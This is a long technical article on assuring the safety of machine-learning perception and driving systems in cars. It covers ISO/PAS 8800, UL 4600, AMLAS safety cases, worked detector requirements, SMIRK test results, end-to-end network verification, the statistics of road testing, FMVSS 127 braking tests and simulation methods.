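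The dataset has its own lifecycle, from safety analysis and requirements through design and collection to maintenance. In the safety analysis, developers look for ways the data could produce unsafe behaviour. For SMIRK, this might have revealed that the data included no girls. Developers then verify that the data meet the written requirements, such as a minimum number of children, and validate that those requirements suit the roads where the car will drive. A dataset that meets every written requirement can still fail validation if the requirements leave out people in wheelchairs.

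An annex in ISO's August 2024 draft lists possible design measures, including redundant components, ways to handle inputs unlike the training data, and calibration, which makes a model's confidence scores match how often it is right. The annex also covers deploying a model in a car. Developers often compress the model, or train a smaller one to imitate it, to fit it on the vehicle's computer. They then have to check for differences between the two versions, because test results for the large model may not hold for the small one.

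Developers test the learned component alone and then as part of the larger system, using both simulation and physical tests. The Uber crash in Tempe is a reason to test at both levels, because the fatal fault lay in how the path predictor handled changes in an object's label, and separate tests of the classifier and the predictor could have missed it. Verification checks the test results against the written requirements. Validation checks whether the system is safe in its intended use, which can reveal that a requirement was wrong.

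The **assurance argument** is the safety case for the AI system. It combines numerical targets with reasoning in words. ISO's draft includes an example structure for supervised learning (training a model on labelled data), which adds short supporting arguments where a critic might have doubts. For instance, a measured miss rate might need a separate argument that the labels behind it are accurate. BSI, the British standards body, published Hawkins's traffic-sign detector as a worked example of the lifecycle, but notes that it does not address every requirement.

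After sale, the manufacturer must collect field data and judge whether they reveal new risks. Where necessary, it must retrain, revalidate and reapprove the model before sending it to cars. It must also re-examine the assurance argument periodically.

ISO gives an engine controller that uses AI to optimise performance as an example of what ISO/PAS 8800 covers. ISO 21448 covers functions that need awareness of the car's surroundings, so it does not apply to that controller. A learned model in the car that predicts brake wear could also fall under ISO/PAS 8800 if engineers rely on the prediction for safety.

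However, many maintenance models, including the truck-fleet ones, run outside the vehicle. The ISO document covers the effects that such external AI can have on the vehicle, but not the AI's development. It can serve as a reference for that development if the other domain has no guidance. A manufacturer could therefore apply the full lifecycle to its pedestrian detector but have no specific obligation to do the same for the model that warns of a failing battery.

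### What ISO/PAS 8800 leaves open

The document sets no numerical pass mark, so a developer can't use it to decide whether a 7% miss rate is good enough. ISO explains that AI has too many uses in cars, and changes too fast, for anyone to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. The document instead offers principles from which each project builds its own argument.

ISO states that the document focuses on machine learning but not on the details of specific methods, such as deep neural networks. Nearly all modern camera detectors are deep neural networks. The annexes partly fill this gap, but they are informative, so a manufacturer can conform without following them.

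It is also only a publicly available specification (PAS), a form ISO uses to publish guidance quickly, with less agreement among its members than a full International Standard needs. A PAS can last six years at most, after which ISO has to convert it into another kind of document or withdraw it.

### UL 4600 and the related documents

The first edition of UL 4600, UL's *Standard for Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2020), requires a safety case that contains essentially all the material needed to judge safety, and provides long lists of topics for developers to consider. The third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), assumes that the vehicle operates without human supervision. It therefore does not cover driver assistance, although a manufacturer can borrow its methods.

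The most useful of these methods is probably the safety performance indicator, a measurement with a limit, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. Suppose the claim is that the detector almost always recognises pedestrians before they are within 50 metres. The manufacturer could record how far away each pedestrian is when first detected, counting only those who were in view beyond 50 metres, and set a limit of one late detection per thousand. If the fleet exceeds the limit, the claim is false even if nobody has been hurt, and the developers have to improve the detector or revise the case.

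Such an indicator misses some failures, because a pedestrian whom the car never detects goes unrecorded unless another sensor picks them up. In driver assistance, the driver's reactions can partly fill this gap. For example, counting how often drivers press the accelerator to cancel needless braking could test a claim that ghost braking is rare.

ISO/TS 5083 covers the safety of automated driving systems, which the driver does not supervise. ISO describes one of the document's annexes as an application of ISO/PAS 8800 to such systems. The document is only indirectly relevant to driver assistance, for instance when a manufacturer uses the same detector in both kinds of system.

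ISO/IEC TR 5469, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), is a technical report for all industries, written jointly by ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It distinguishes AI that performs a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard equipment controlled by AI, and AI that engineers use to design safety functions. SMIRK combines the first two, because hand-written rules reject impossible detections from its learned detector. The report also classifies AI technologies by how well existing safety standards fit them. ISO considers ISO 26262 sufficient for the simplest class, which is unlikely to include a pedestrian detector with millions of fitted parameters.

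### Revisions under way in 2026

ISO is revising all three of its main standards. It marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and has abandoned an earlier plan to split it into further specifications. In October it registered two parts of a new ISO 8800 series, both planned as full International Standards. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1* will define terms and concepts. *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* will set general requirements for any kind of AI, and later parts are to add more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning. The series could eventually supply the missing detail on neural networks, but both parts are at the very start of the process.

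A second edition of ISO 21448 reached the working-draft stage in July, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*. The third edition of ISO 26262 is slightly further along, and comments on a working draft of its vocabulary closed in March, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 1*. UL's *ISO 26262第三版值得期待的新内容* (2024), a Chinese-language article, expected the third edition in 2027, with its software part adapted to machine learning and new guidance on training data. That date looks optimistic because the formal ballots are still to come.

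The ISO/IEC TS 22440 series will also succeed ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report that gives information but sets no requirements. DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, a project notice from the German standards body, describes a first part that sets requirements for use alongside existing safety standards. The third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, gives examples. Voting on a committee draft of it closed in April 2026.

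### Does following the process show that the model is reliable?

Critics object that these standards mostly regulate the development process, although the public needs to know how well the model performs. ISO describes some requirements of ISO 26262 as a way to demonstrate an organisation's capability. A careful process is reasonable evidence that hand-written software is sound, since most faults come from human mistakes that careful review can find. It is much weaker evidence for a learned detector. Two teams can follow every clause, keep perfect records and produce detectors that miss different pedestrians. The same can happen when one team trains a model twice from different random starting values. An auditor can confirm that the team analysed its dataset, but cannot calculate the detector's miss rate from that analysis.

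Becker and colleagues point out that under ISO 26262, engineers deal with unreasonable risk by following the standard's recommendations, and that the industry considers the remaining risk acceptable. By this definition, the remaining risk would count as acceptable even if the recommendations did little to reduce risk for a particular kind of software.

Defenders of the process reply that there is no agreed measure of reliability to replace it. A miss rate depends on which images the testers choose, who labelled them, and whether misses are counted per image or per encounter. It also has no simple relation to harm. For random hardware faults at level D, ISO 26262 sets a target of fewer than one dangerous failure in a hundred million hours. To compare a 7% miss rate with that figure, engineers would need to know how often a pedestrian is in the car's path, how long each run of misses lasts,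 and how often the driver brakes in time. A fixed pass mark on a public set of images would avoid those questions, but manufacturers would soon tune their detectors to that set.

The reply explains why the standards have no pass mark, but a well-run process is still not evidence about the detector. That evidence has to come from tests and from use on the road. ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 require the manufacturer to write down a target and argue for it, which gives a reviewer something definite to challenge. A manufacturer could probably follow both documents closely and still choose a lax target, and a reviewer it employs might be slow to object.

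## How is a safety case for a learned detector built, step by step?

ISO/PAS 8800 leaves developers to set the pass mark, so a safety case depends on how well they choose and defend their targets. In January 2025, Hawkins worked through these choices one at a time for BSI, using a traffic-sign detector as the example. The detector is part of a self-driving platform, but driver assistance that responds to signs needs the same kind of software. Hawkins considers only functional insufficiencies and assumes that engineers deal with hardware faults elsewhere.

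### From a missed sign to a limit on missed images

The main hazard is that the car misses a stop sign and enters a junction at speed. Engineers first decide how many missed stop signs per 1,000 miles are acceptable. They then divide that number by how many stop signs the car is likely to encounter over that distance, which gives the acceptable chance of missing any one sign. Hawkins gives no figures for this step, but if the limit were one miss per 1,000 miles and the car encountered 200 stop signs over that distance, the acceptable chance would be 0.5%.

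A detector works on single images, but the camera takes many images of the same sign as the car approaches, so the decision software can wait for several detections before it brakes. Engineers have to decide how many detections it needs and how far from the sign they must occur. A car braking gently at 2 m/s² needs 48 metres to stop from 50 km/h and 123 metres from 80 km/h.

Hawkins arrives at three safety requirements (SR) for the detector:

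- **SR1:** it detects a stop sign on the car's planned path, in the correct location, in 95% of images taken within 80 metres of the sign.
- **SR2:** where there is no stop sign, it does not detect one "with a probability > 99% per frame".
- **SR3:** it places the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position.

Read literally, SR2 would allow a false detection in 99% of images. Hawkins presumably means that the detector must correctly report no sign in at least 99% of them, which allows false detections in up to 1%.

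### What the requirements allow

At 50 km/h, a car covers 80 metres in 5.8 seconds. A camera that delivers ten images a second takes about 57 images in that time, and SR1 allows the detector to miss the sign in roughly three of them. If misses were independent, SR1 would be very strict, because the chance of missing ten given images in a row would be 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion.

Now suppose that one stop sign in twenty is faded or partly behind a branch, and that the detector misses it in all 57 images but never misses the other nineteen. The average detection rate is still 95%, so the detector meets SR1. Over 1,000 miles with 200 stop signs, the car would pass ten without detecting them, but the limit in the earlier example was one.

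Less extreme patterns of misses also satisfy SR1. The detector could miss one sign in ten throughout the first half of the approach and first report it at 40 metres. A car travelling at 50 km/h could still stop in time if it braked immediately at 2.4 m/s². This delay and the complete failure satisfy SR1 equally well. A requirement on whole approaches would distinguish between the two, for example that the detector report 99.5% of signs in at least three consecutive images before the car is within 50 metres.

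SR2 has the same weakness. At ten images a second, a 1% false-detection rate produces one false stop sign every ten seconds on average, or 360 an hour. The decision software has to filter these out. If it waits for three detections in a row and the errors are independent, a false sign gets through about once in 28 hours. But an advertising board that resembles a stop sign can cause false detections in many consecutive images, and the filter lets most of these through.

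### How engineers score a detector

Developers next turn the safety requirements into scores they can measure on labelled images. They usually count a detection as correct if its **intersection over union** (IoU) reaches a set minimum, commonly 0.5. IoU is the area shared by the detector's box and the labeller's box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. If both boxes are 20 pixels square and one lies five pixels to the right of the other, they share 300 pixels and cover 500, so the IoU is 0.6. A box below the minimum counts as a false detection even if it partly covers a real sign.

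**Precision** is the share of reported signs that are correct, and **recall** is the share of real signs that the detector reports. If a test set contains 100 stop signs and the detector reports 96, of which 92 are correct, precision is 92/96, or about 96%, and recall is 92/100, or 92%. Lowering the confidence threshold raises recall but usually reduces precision.

**Average precision** combines the results at all thresholds. Suppose a test set contains four signs, and developers sort the detector's reports from most to least confident. The first, second and fourth reports are correct, the third is false, and the detector never finds the fourth sign. Precision is 1 when the detector finds the first sign, 1 at the second and 3/4 at the third, and the missed sign counts as 0. The average of these four values is 0.69. **Mean average precision** (mAP) is the mean of average precision over several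 classes of object, and sometimes also over several IoU minimums.

Hawkins requires an mAP of at least 0.90 for stop signs specifically. If the requirement were averaged over all 43 classes in the dataset, a detector that scored 0.92 on each of the other 42 could pass with a score of 0.06 on stop signs.

Hawkins says that developers must justify why 0.90 is enough to satisfy SR1, SR2 and SR3. That would be difficult, because a detector that finds 90% of stop signs and never makes a false detection has an average precision of 0.90 but falls short of the 95% recall in SR1. Average precision also combines results from every threshold, but the car uses only one. Developers would have a stronger argument if they reported recall and false detections separately at the threshold the car will use.

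SR3 is even harder to connect to the score, because IoU compares boxes in pixels while SR3 sets a limit in metres. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 75 cm wide covers about 9.4 pixels at 80 metres. If the detector draws the box one pixel too narrow and one pixel too short, the IoU is 0.80, which passes easily. Software that judges distance from the size of the box would then place the sign at about 90 metres, ten metres too far away. Hawkins suggests showing that boxes which fail on IoU also fail on distance. The safety case must show the converse, that boxes which pass on IoU also meet the 1.2-metre limit.

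### German images for British roads

The detector must keep its score of 0.90 in varied conditions. Hawkins lists four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three levels each of ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. That makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations, although some, such as strong glare in dense fog, may never occur.

The dataset has roughly 52,000 images in 43 classes, or about 1,200 per class. Developers set aside a fifth for internal testing, which leaves about 970 per class for training. Even if these were spread evenly across the combinations, each class would have less than one training image per combination. Five data requirements (DR) govern how developers fill and check the dataset.

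| Requirement | How developers check or meet it | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| DR1: images represent those from the car's own camera | They compare the cameras' performance and resolution | Whether the German surroundings resemble British ones |
| DR2: every sign is one found on UK roads | They remove signs that Britain does not use | How the detector handles British signs that Germany does not use |
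| DR3: each box encloses the whole sign | They train the labellers and inspect random samples | Errors outside the samples |
| DR4: each type of sign appears equally often | They merge rare wildlife warnings into one class and drop surplus speed-limit signs | Whether the detector can tell the merged signs apart |
| DR5: the data cover every viable combination of conditions | They add synthetic fog, glare and rain | Whether the synthetic images affect the detector as real weather does |

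Developers create images of fog with simple mathematical models and images of glare and rain with generative AI, then inspect random samples. Some of the evidence about bad weather is therefore limited by the quality of the image generator. An image can look realistic to a person and still affect a detector differently from real rain.

German stop signs look much like British ones, so the evidence for that class may transfer fairly well. Other classes are riskier, such as speed limits, because a "50" sign means 50 km/h in Germany but 50 mph (80 km/h) in Britain. Even if the detector read the number correctly, the car would still use the wrong speed limit if later software applied the wrong unit. British traffic also keeps left, which changes where roadside signs usually appear in the image. Developers could address much of this doubt by testing the finished detector on images collected in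 Britain.

### Choosing and verifying the model

To save training time, the developers in the example start from a network previously used in an autonomous truck. They retrain it many times with different settings and discard the versions that fail the requirements on the internal test data. They then choose the remaining version with the best balance between missed and false detections and record their reasons.

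Choosing the best of many models on the same test data tends to overstate its performance, since part of its lead may be luck with those images. People who took no part in development therefore create a separate dataset for the final verification. They add images at the extremes of each condition, and combinations that human drivers find difficult, such as a partly hidden sign in fog and low light.

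Fog is the main concern for this camera, and the developers aim to show that the detector spots stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent driver. They use DeepCert to find how much artificial haze the detector can tolerate. This method combines testing with formal verification (mathematical proof about a network's output). The chosen model keeps its score of 0.90 up to a haze level of 0.5.

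This result falls short of the aim. Hawkins gives no human score for the same haze and does not convert 0.5 into metres of visibility, which a driver or someone defining an ODD would need. If "high" fog on the list of conditions is thicker than 0.5, the detector fails its robustness requirement. Hawkins notes that developers may then have to limit the system to lighter fog, in which case the car must also detect when the fog is too thick. He presents the example as one pass through a process that a real project would repeat many times.

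### The AMLAS method

The example closely follows AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building safety cases for learned components. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) published the first version in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives the current account and uses the same traffic-sign detector as its example.

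AMLAS has six stages:

1. Define the component's role, its surroundings and the safety requirements that apply to it.
2. Turn those into machine-learning requirements and show that they are equivalent.
3. Specify, collect and check the data.
4. Train the model and justify the choices.
5. Verify the model on data that the developers did not use.
6. Test the component inside the complete system.

Each stage has a list of records to keep and an argument pattern, a template with blanks for the project's details. Engineers usually draw the argument in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that divides a claim into smaller claims until evidence such as test results can support each one. Assumptions appear beside the claims that depend on them. In the stop-sign example, the claim that the detector meets SR1 would rest on the claim that its mAP is at least 0.90, which the verification results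 would support.

A reviewer can use such a diagram to find the weak step, here the one from SR1 to the mAP, but the diagram does not strengthen it. A project could fill in every template and still have the gap. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) also object, in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, that AMLAS requires a lot of manual work and concentrates on the period before sale. Paterson and colleagues mainly address models trained on labelled data before deployment, and not generative models such as large language models.

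### What SMIRK's published results reveal

SMIRK, the simulated pedestrian-braking system, has a complete AMLAS safety case, with public data and results. Borg and colleagues trained its detector on three simulated adults. For the final verification, engineers from outside the development team tested it on three figures new to the detector: a woman, a boy and a male road worker.

On its own, the detector missed only 0.18% of pedestrians within 50 metres, far below the 7% limit. However, it made false detections in 0.21% of images, above the 0.1% limit. The developers had therefore added the second learned model, which rejects objects that look unlike the training data. With this check, false detections fell to 0.015%, but misses within 50 metres rose to 3.2%.

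The check caused 2,762 more misses, all within 50 metres, and 2,546 of them involved the road worker. Over all distances, the complete system missed him in 3.8% of images and the woman in 0.13%. The training data contained no road workers, so his clothing probably made him look like an anomaly. SMIRK still met its overall limit of 7%, because that limit is high enough to be met even when the system performs badly for one group.

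SMIRK has the kind of rule about consecutive images that SR1 lacks. As written, the rule lets the detector miss a pedestrian more than once in at most 1% of five-image sequences, but the results tables apply a limit of 3%. The detector with the added check scored 2.3%, which meets the limit in the tables but not the written one. Borg and colleagues nevertheless conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. Outsiders can find this discrepancy only because the developers published their safety case in such detail, which manufacturers rarely do.

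The tests of the whole system were more encouraging but much smaller. The developers varied six factors, including the pedestrian's speed, appearance and direction, which gave 2,430 combinations. They used pairwise testing to reduce these to 25 simulated drives in which every pair of values occurred together at least once. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity in all 25, including those with the road worker. It still hit the pedestrian in two drives that began with the pedestrian 15 or 20 metres ahead, but both passed because the test only required the car to start braking.

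Pairwise testing could also reduce the 1,728 conditions for the stop-sign detector to between 16 and a few dozen. It would not guarantee a test that combines fog, low light and a partly hidden sign, because that combination involves three factors. Developers would have to add such cases by hand, as they do in Hawkins's example.

### When one network steers the car

All these requirements assume that the detector produces an output that engineers can compare with a label. In an end-to-end system, a single learned network turns camera images directly into driving commands. Developers like this design because they can train the whole system to drive well, instead of training separate parts whose errors accumulate. *UniSTPA* (Kou, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes monolithic networks, which have no separate parts, from modular ones, which keep stages such as perception and planning but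 train them together.

A monolithic network that steers and brakes doesn't have to report stop signs, so SR1 has no output to apply to. Engineers could instead require the car to stop at the sign, but they would then get only one result each time the car approached a sign, whereas a detector gives them 57 images to score. Recorded drives also become less useful, because a new version of the network may steer differently, and the camera would have seen different images from that point on.

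Faults are also harder to trace. After the Uber crash in Tempe, investigators could follow the changing labels for Elaine Herzberg and find the rule that discarded her earlier positions. A monolithic network might have failed to brake for her without leaving a comparable record. A modular network outputs intermediate results, but its planner may rely on information that those results don't show. If so, high recall would be weaker evidence that the car drives safely.

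### Proposals for end-to-end networks

Alex Kendall, chief executive of the British end-to-end driving company Wayve, accepts that more training data alone will not solve the problem. In Sequoia Capital's interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, he says the system also needs a design that allows a "robust behavioral safety case", meaning a case about what the car does. Most recent proposals concern how to organise such a case.

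Kou and colleagues extend STPA, a hazard-analysis method for finding unsafe commands in a control loop. Ordinary STPA treats the driving network as a single unit and examines it in operation. Their version also examines data collection, training and verification, as well as the modules inside the network. Applied to a highway-driving function, it identified hazards such as incomplete road scenes that bias the training data. The method can help developers decide what to look for, but it provides no evidence that the finished network is safe. The module analysis also requires a modular network.

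Chen and colleagues, who include a Wayve employee, propose a template for the whole safety case. It covers 15 steps, from collecting requirements to updating cars after sale, and lists six factors to examine at each step, including people, tools and methods. This gives developers 90 places to look for a missing claim. They must also record "defeaters", specific reasons a claim might be false, and either answer them or accept the remaining risk. For the stop-sign detector, one defeater could be that labellers overlooked the same small signs the detector misses.

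The template replaces the claim that the vehicle is safe with the claim that it meets all its requirements, supported by a side claim that those requirements are complete and correct. For an end-to-end network, that side claim is the hardest part of the argument, and no template can prove it.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, address networks that also take instructions in ordinary language. They argue that the car rejects dangerous instructions and accepts safe ones in nine situations, such as overtaking and reversing. Engineers can test this without any detector output, for instance by telling the car to reverse when someone is standing behind it. But the safety case they built for SimLingo, a research system that runs in a simulator, also includes the goal of processing camera information properly, and measuring "properly" brings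 back the original difficulty.

Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher (2026), in *Testing Between the Test Cases*, put a numerical requirement on the steering itself. They trained small networks to steer a simulated car at 20 mph on a highway and on an urban main road. The lane is 3.5 metres wide and the car 2.16 metres, so a centred car has 0.67 metres to spare on each side. For a steady steering error, the largest the car can tolerate before it leaves the lane is:

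error in radians = 2 × wheelbase × spare width ÷ (speed² × duration²)

The duration of 1.85 seconds is based on when cars began to leave the lane on the highway. With a wheelbase of three metres, the limit is about 0.84 degrees. At 40 mph it would be a quarter of that.

They then took pairs of images from the same points on the road, one in clear conditions and one in fog, at night or in low sun. Blending each pair simulates the disturbance at every strength from 0 to 1. A formal method called bound propagation uses the network's fitted numbers to calculate a range guaranteed to contain its steering output at all of those strengths. The network passes if its average steering error along the route stays within the limit.

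The researchers compared this calculation with simulated drives in 12 cases of fog, night or low sun, and the two methods agreed in ten. In the other two, the car kept its lane in simulation but the network failed the calculation. The calculation allows the strength of the fog or darkness to change from one point to the next, and none of the simulated drives included such changes.

One network was trained only in clear conditions. On the urban road, its calculated error exceeded the limit only at intermediate strengths of fog and low sun, reaching 101% of the limit at a fog strength of 0.41 and 187% at a low-sun strength of 0.60. At full strength, the error was 69% of the limit in fog and 37% in low sun, so a check at full strength alone would have passed the network. A test at a few fixed levels, such as the four levels of fog for the stop-sign detector, could also miss such a peak.

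These two cases also show a problem with the method. At full strength, the car left its lane on every drive even though the calculated error was within the limit. The verdicts agreed only because the calculated error exceeded the limit at intermediate strengths, at which nobody had driven the car. One possible explanation for the mismatch at full strength is that the calculation averages errors along the route, so a pull to the left can cancel a pull to the right even if either would take the car out of its lane.

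A blend also only approximates lighter fog, because real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. The largest network the researchers verified had about 102,000 artificial neurons and controlled only the steering, and larger networks take more computation to verify. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that formal verification of such systems remains far less developed than benchmark testing, which still supplies most of the public evidence about their safety.

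## What can track tests, simulation and road miles prove?

Formal proof cannot yet cover a full-sized driving system, so manufacturers rely on driving prototypes on public roads, staging emergencies on test tracks, simulating traffic and studying crash records after sale. Each method supports a different kind of claim, and a good result from one is often weak evidence for the claims the others test.

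### Miles without a failure

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failures is very unlikely, so engineers can rule out any p that would make the run less than 5% likely. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. After 1,000 trials with no failures, engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below three in 1,000.

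About 1.2 people die on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that a car is no worse than this, a manufacturer needs 250 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 0.000000012). *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, gives 275 million miles because it uses a slightly lower death rate of 1.09. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

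A single death during testing raises the requirement to about 395 million miles, since the upper bound on the death rate after one death in n miles is 4.7/n. More precise claims require far more driving. To estimate the death rate to within 20%, a manufacturer would have to observe about 96 deaths, which would take eight billion miles at the average rate. Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before sale.

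Customers can accumulate road miles with driver assistance quickly, but those miles test the driver and the software together. A million cars that each cover 12,000 miles a year, with the system switched on for a tenth of that distance, would accumulate 250 million assisted miles in about eleven weeks. The software could make a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and still have a clean record if drivers always corrected it.

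Road miles are better evidence about frequent failures. To support the claim that a car brakes hard for no reason less than once in 100,000 miles, a manufacturer needs 300,000 miles without such an event. Ten test cars covering 300 miles a day could drive that distance in 100 days. The routes would have to vary, because a car that makes a thousand trips along one motorway passes the same signs and bridges each time, so the trips are not independent trials.

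### What a software update does to the record

The 3/n calculation also assumes that p stays the same. Suppose a fleet drives 250 million miles without a death, but the manufacturer updates the software four times, so each of five versions covers 50 million miles. The newest version's record shows only that its death rate is below six per 100 million miles, which is five times the US average. An update can make the software worse, as the Cruise release that led to the bus collision did. The manufacturer can therefore use the earlier miles to lower that limit only if none of its updates did so, which is what it is trying to show.

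How much of the earlier evidence still applies depends on the change. Retraining a detector can change its response to any image, while correcting a conversion from miles to kilometres doesn't affect the detector. Developers can run recorded drives through the old and new versions of a detector and inspect every encounter where the outputs differ. If the outputs almost always match, much of the earlier evidence probably still applies. But this comparison covers only situations in the recordings, and the most important failures may be too rare to appear there.

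### Braking tests on a track

On a track, testers can stage an emergency instead of waiting years for one. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127, which NHTSA issued in May 2024, requires automatic braking on new cars and light trucks and sets tests in which the car must stop or slow down without touching the target.

| Target | Car's speed | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped or slower vehicle ahead | up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes | Daylight |
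| Vehicle ahead that brakes | 50 or 80 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult crossing from the right | up to 60 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Child running out from behind parked cars | up to 50 km/h | Daylight |
| Adult standing in the lane | up to 55 km/h | Daylight and darkness |
| Adult walking along the lane | up to 65 km/h | Daylight and darkness |

Daylight tests require at least 2,000 lux. Darkness tests require at most 0.2 lux, roughly the light of a full moon, and the car must pass them with both low and high beams. Testers avoid driving towards or away from a low sun, so a car can comply without being tested against one of the most common causes of camera problems.

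The rule requires less above the test speeds. According to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026), the system must brake for an imminent collision with a vehicle at up to 90 mph (145 km/h), but must avoid the collision completely only at up to 62 mph (100 km/h). For pedestrians, it must brake at up to 45 mph (72 km/h).

Two further tests check for false activation. The car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those that cover roadworks in one test, and between two parked cars in the other. It fails if the system adds braking of 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) or more. The plate is a sensible choice because it reflects radar strongly, but neither test resembles the tree and bridge shadows that may confuse a camera. The gentlest slowdowns in NHTSA's Tesla file, at about 1.5 m/s², would have stayed within the limit.

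Passing a track test shows that the car can avoid a collision in that scenario, but gives little evidence of how reliably it does so. Five successes in a row give a 95% upper confidence bound of 45% on the failure rate (using the exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/n for so few trials). Repeating the scenario hundreds of times could lower that bound, but the result would still apply only to the same dummy on the same dry track.

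### The delay to FMVSS 127

Manufacturers do not have to comply with the rule yet, and its dates are uncertain. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), published that November, corrected an error in the test with the hidden child but rejected most of the industry's other requests. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, went to court in January 2025. According to Harris and colleagues, the court put the case on hold the next month while the government reviewed the rule.

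On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking requirement by two years. *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* gives the new deadlines as 1 September 2031 for large manufacturers and 1 September 2032 for small ones. The existing deadlines of September 2029 and September 2030 stand until the agency adopts the proposal. The agency is also asking for data on false braking, and wants to add a procedure to check that the system detects its own malfunctions and warns the driver.

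NHTSA wants to delay the automatic emergency braking standard because 2025 models had difficulty at high speed and in low light in preliminary tests. Perez (2026), in *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*, reports that Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, called the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The test results support NHTSA's view that manufacturers are not ready for the standard. They also strengthen the case for having one, because buyers currently have no guarantee that a new car will brake for a pedestrian at night.

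### Varying the standard test

Manufacturers know the official scenarios in advance and can tune their systems to them. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, tries to counter this in its 2026 protocols by varying the basic scenarios, for example with different lighting and points of impact. Manufacturers predict how the car will perform across the range of scenarios, and testers check a sample of the predictions. The protocols also add tests of how the car responds when a driver presses the accelerator by mistake. They also add drives on public roads to judge whether lane and speed assistance work smoothly enough for people to leave them switched on.

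A small change in the test target can matter more than a change in speed. In January 2025 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, published tests of 2023 models of the Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. An adult-sized dummy crossed in front of each car under different levels of road lighting. According to Collision Repair Mag's *Reflective Risks*, the dummy's outfits included plain black clothes, a reflective jacket, and black clothes with reflective strips on the limbs in a pattern like the one road workers wear.

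In tests of automatic braking, a Honda hit a pedestrian dummy in 84% of runs and a Mazda in 88%, while a Subaru hit it only once. Ionescu's *Auto Braking Tech Doesn't Register Reflective Clothing* (2025) reports that the Honda and the Mazda failed to stop when the dummy wore reflective strips. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) concludes that clothing that makes people stand out to drivers may hide them from these systems.

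The tests do not show why. The strips may overexpose parts of the camera image, or the detectors' training data may include too few people wearing them. SMIRK's check for unusual images also rejected its road worker far more often than its other pedestrians. The Subaru's result suggests that equipment already on sale can solve the problem. FMVSS 127 has no test with reflective clothing, so a car could meet the standard and still fail to brake for a road worker.

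### Choosing which scenarios to simulate

Simulating emergencies is inexpensive, so the difficulty is choosing which ones to simulate. Developers usually start with crash records, recorded drives and standard tests, then describe each scenario by quantities they can vary, such as the pedestrian's walking speed or the height of the sun. Six quantities with ten values each give a million combinations.

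Developers can have a program search simulated scenarios for failures. After each run, the program measures, for example, how close the car came to a pedestrian, and adjusts the scenario to reduce the gap. This finds faults efficiently, but it does not show how often they would occur on the road. A search might find 100 collisions that all depend on a combination of events no driver will ever encounter.

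To estimate a failure rate, engineers can use **importance sampling**. They simulate dangerous conditions more often than these really occur, then correct for it by giving each result a weight:

weight = probability of the condition on the road ÷ its probability in the simulation

Suppose one pedestrian encounter in 1,000 combines low sun with a partly hidden pedestrian. The system fails in 10% of these encounters and almost never in the rest, so its overall failure rate is about 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. If engineers simulate 10,000 encounters in realistic proportions, they should expect one failure but have a 37% chance of seeing none.

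If the engineers now make half of the 10,000 encounters difficult, about 500 of those 5,000 end in failure. Each failure has a weight of 0.001 ÷ 0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 500 × 0.002 ÷ 10,000, which is again one in 10,000. The random error is about 4%. Without importance sampling, the engineers would need roughly five million simulations for the same precision.

The method depends on knowing which encounters are likely to cause failures. An ordinary encounter in this example has a weight of about 2, so one unexpected failure among the ordinary encounters would triple the estimate. The method also assumes that one in 1,000 encounters is difficult. If the share is actually one in 200, the true failure rate is five times higher than the estimate, and more simulation will not reveal the mistake. Road miles help here because ordinary driving shows how common a condition is, even if no crashes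 occur.

### How far to trust the simulator

A simulated camera image is also only an approximation. Real lenses produce flare and collect dirt, and real sensors add noise in the dark. Radar is even harder to simulate because its signals bounce off guard rails and parked cars and return by several routes.

Reflective strips on road workers' clothing send headlight beams back towards the car, so a real camera may record a few glaring bars where there should be a person. A simulator that treats the strips as pale cloth would show a clearly visible pedestrian. The car could then pass every simulated road-worker test in its safety case and still hit road workers on a real road.

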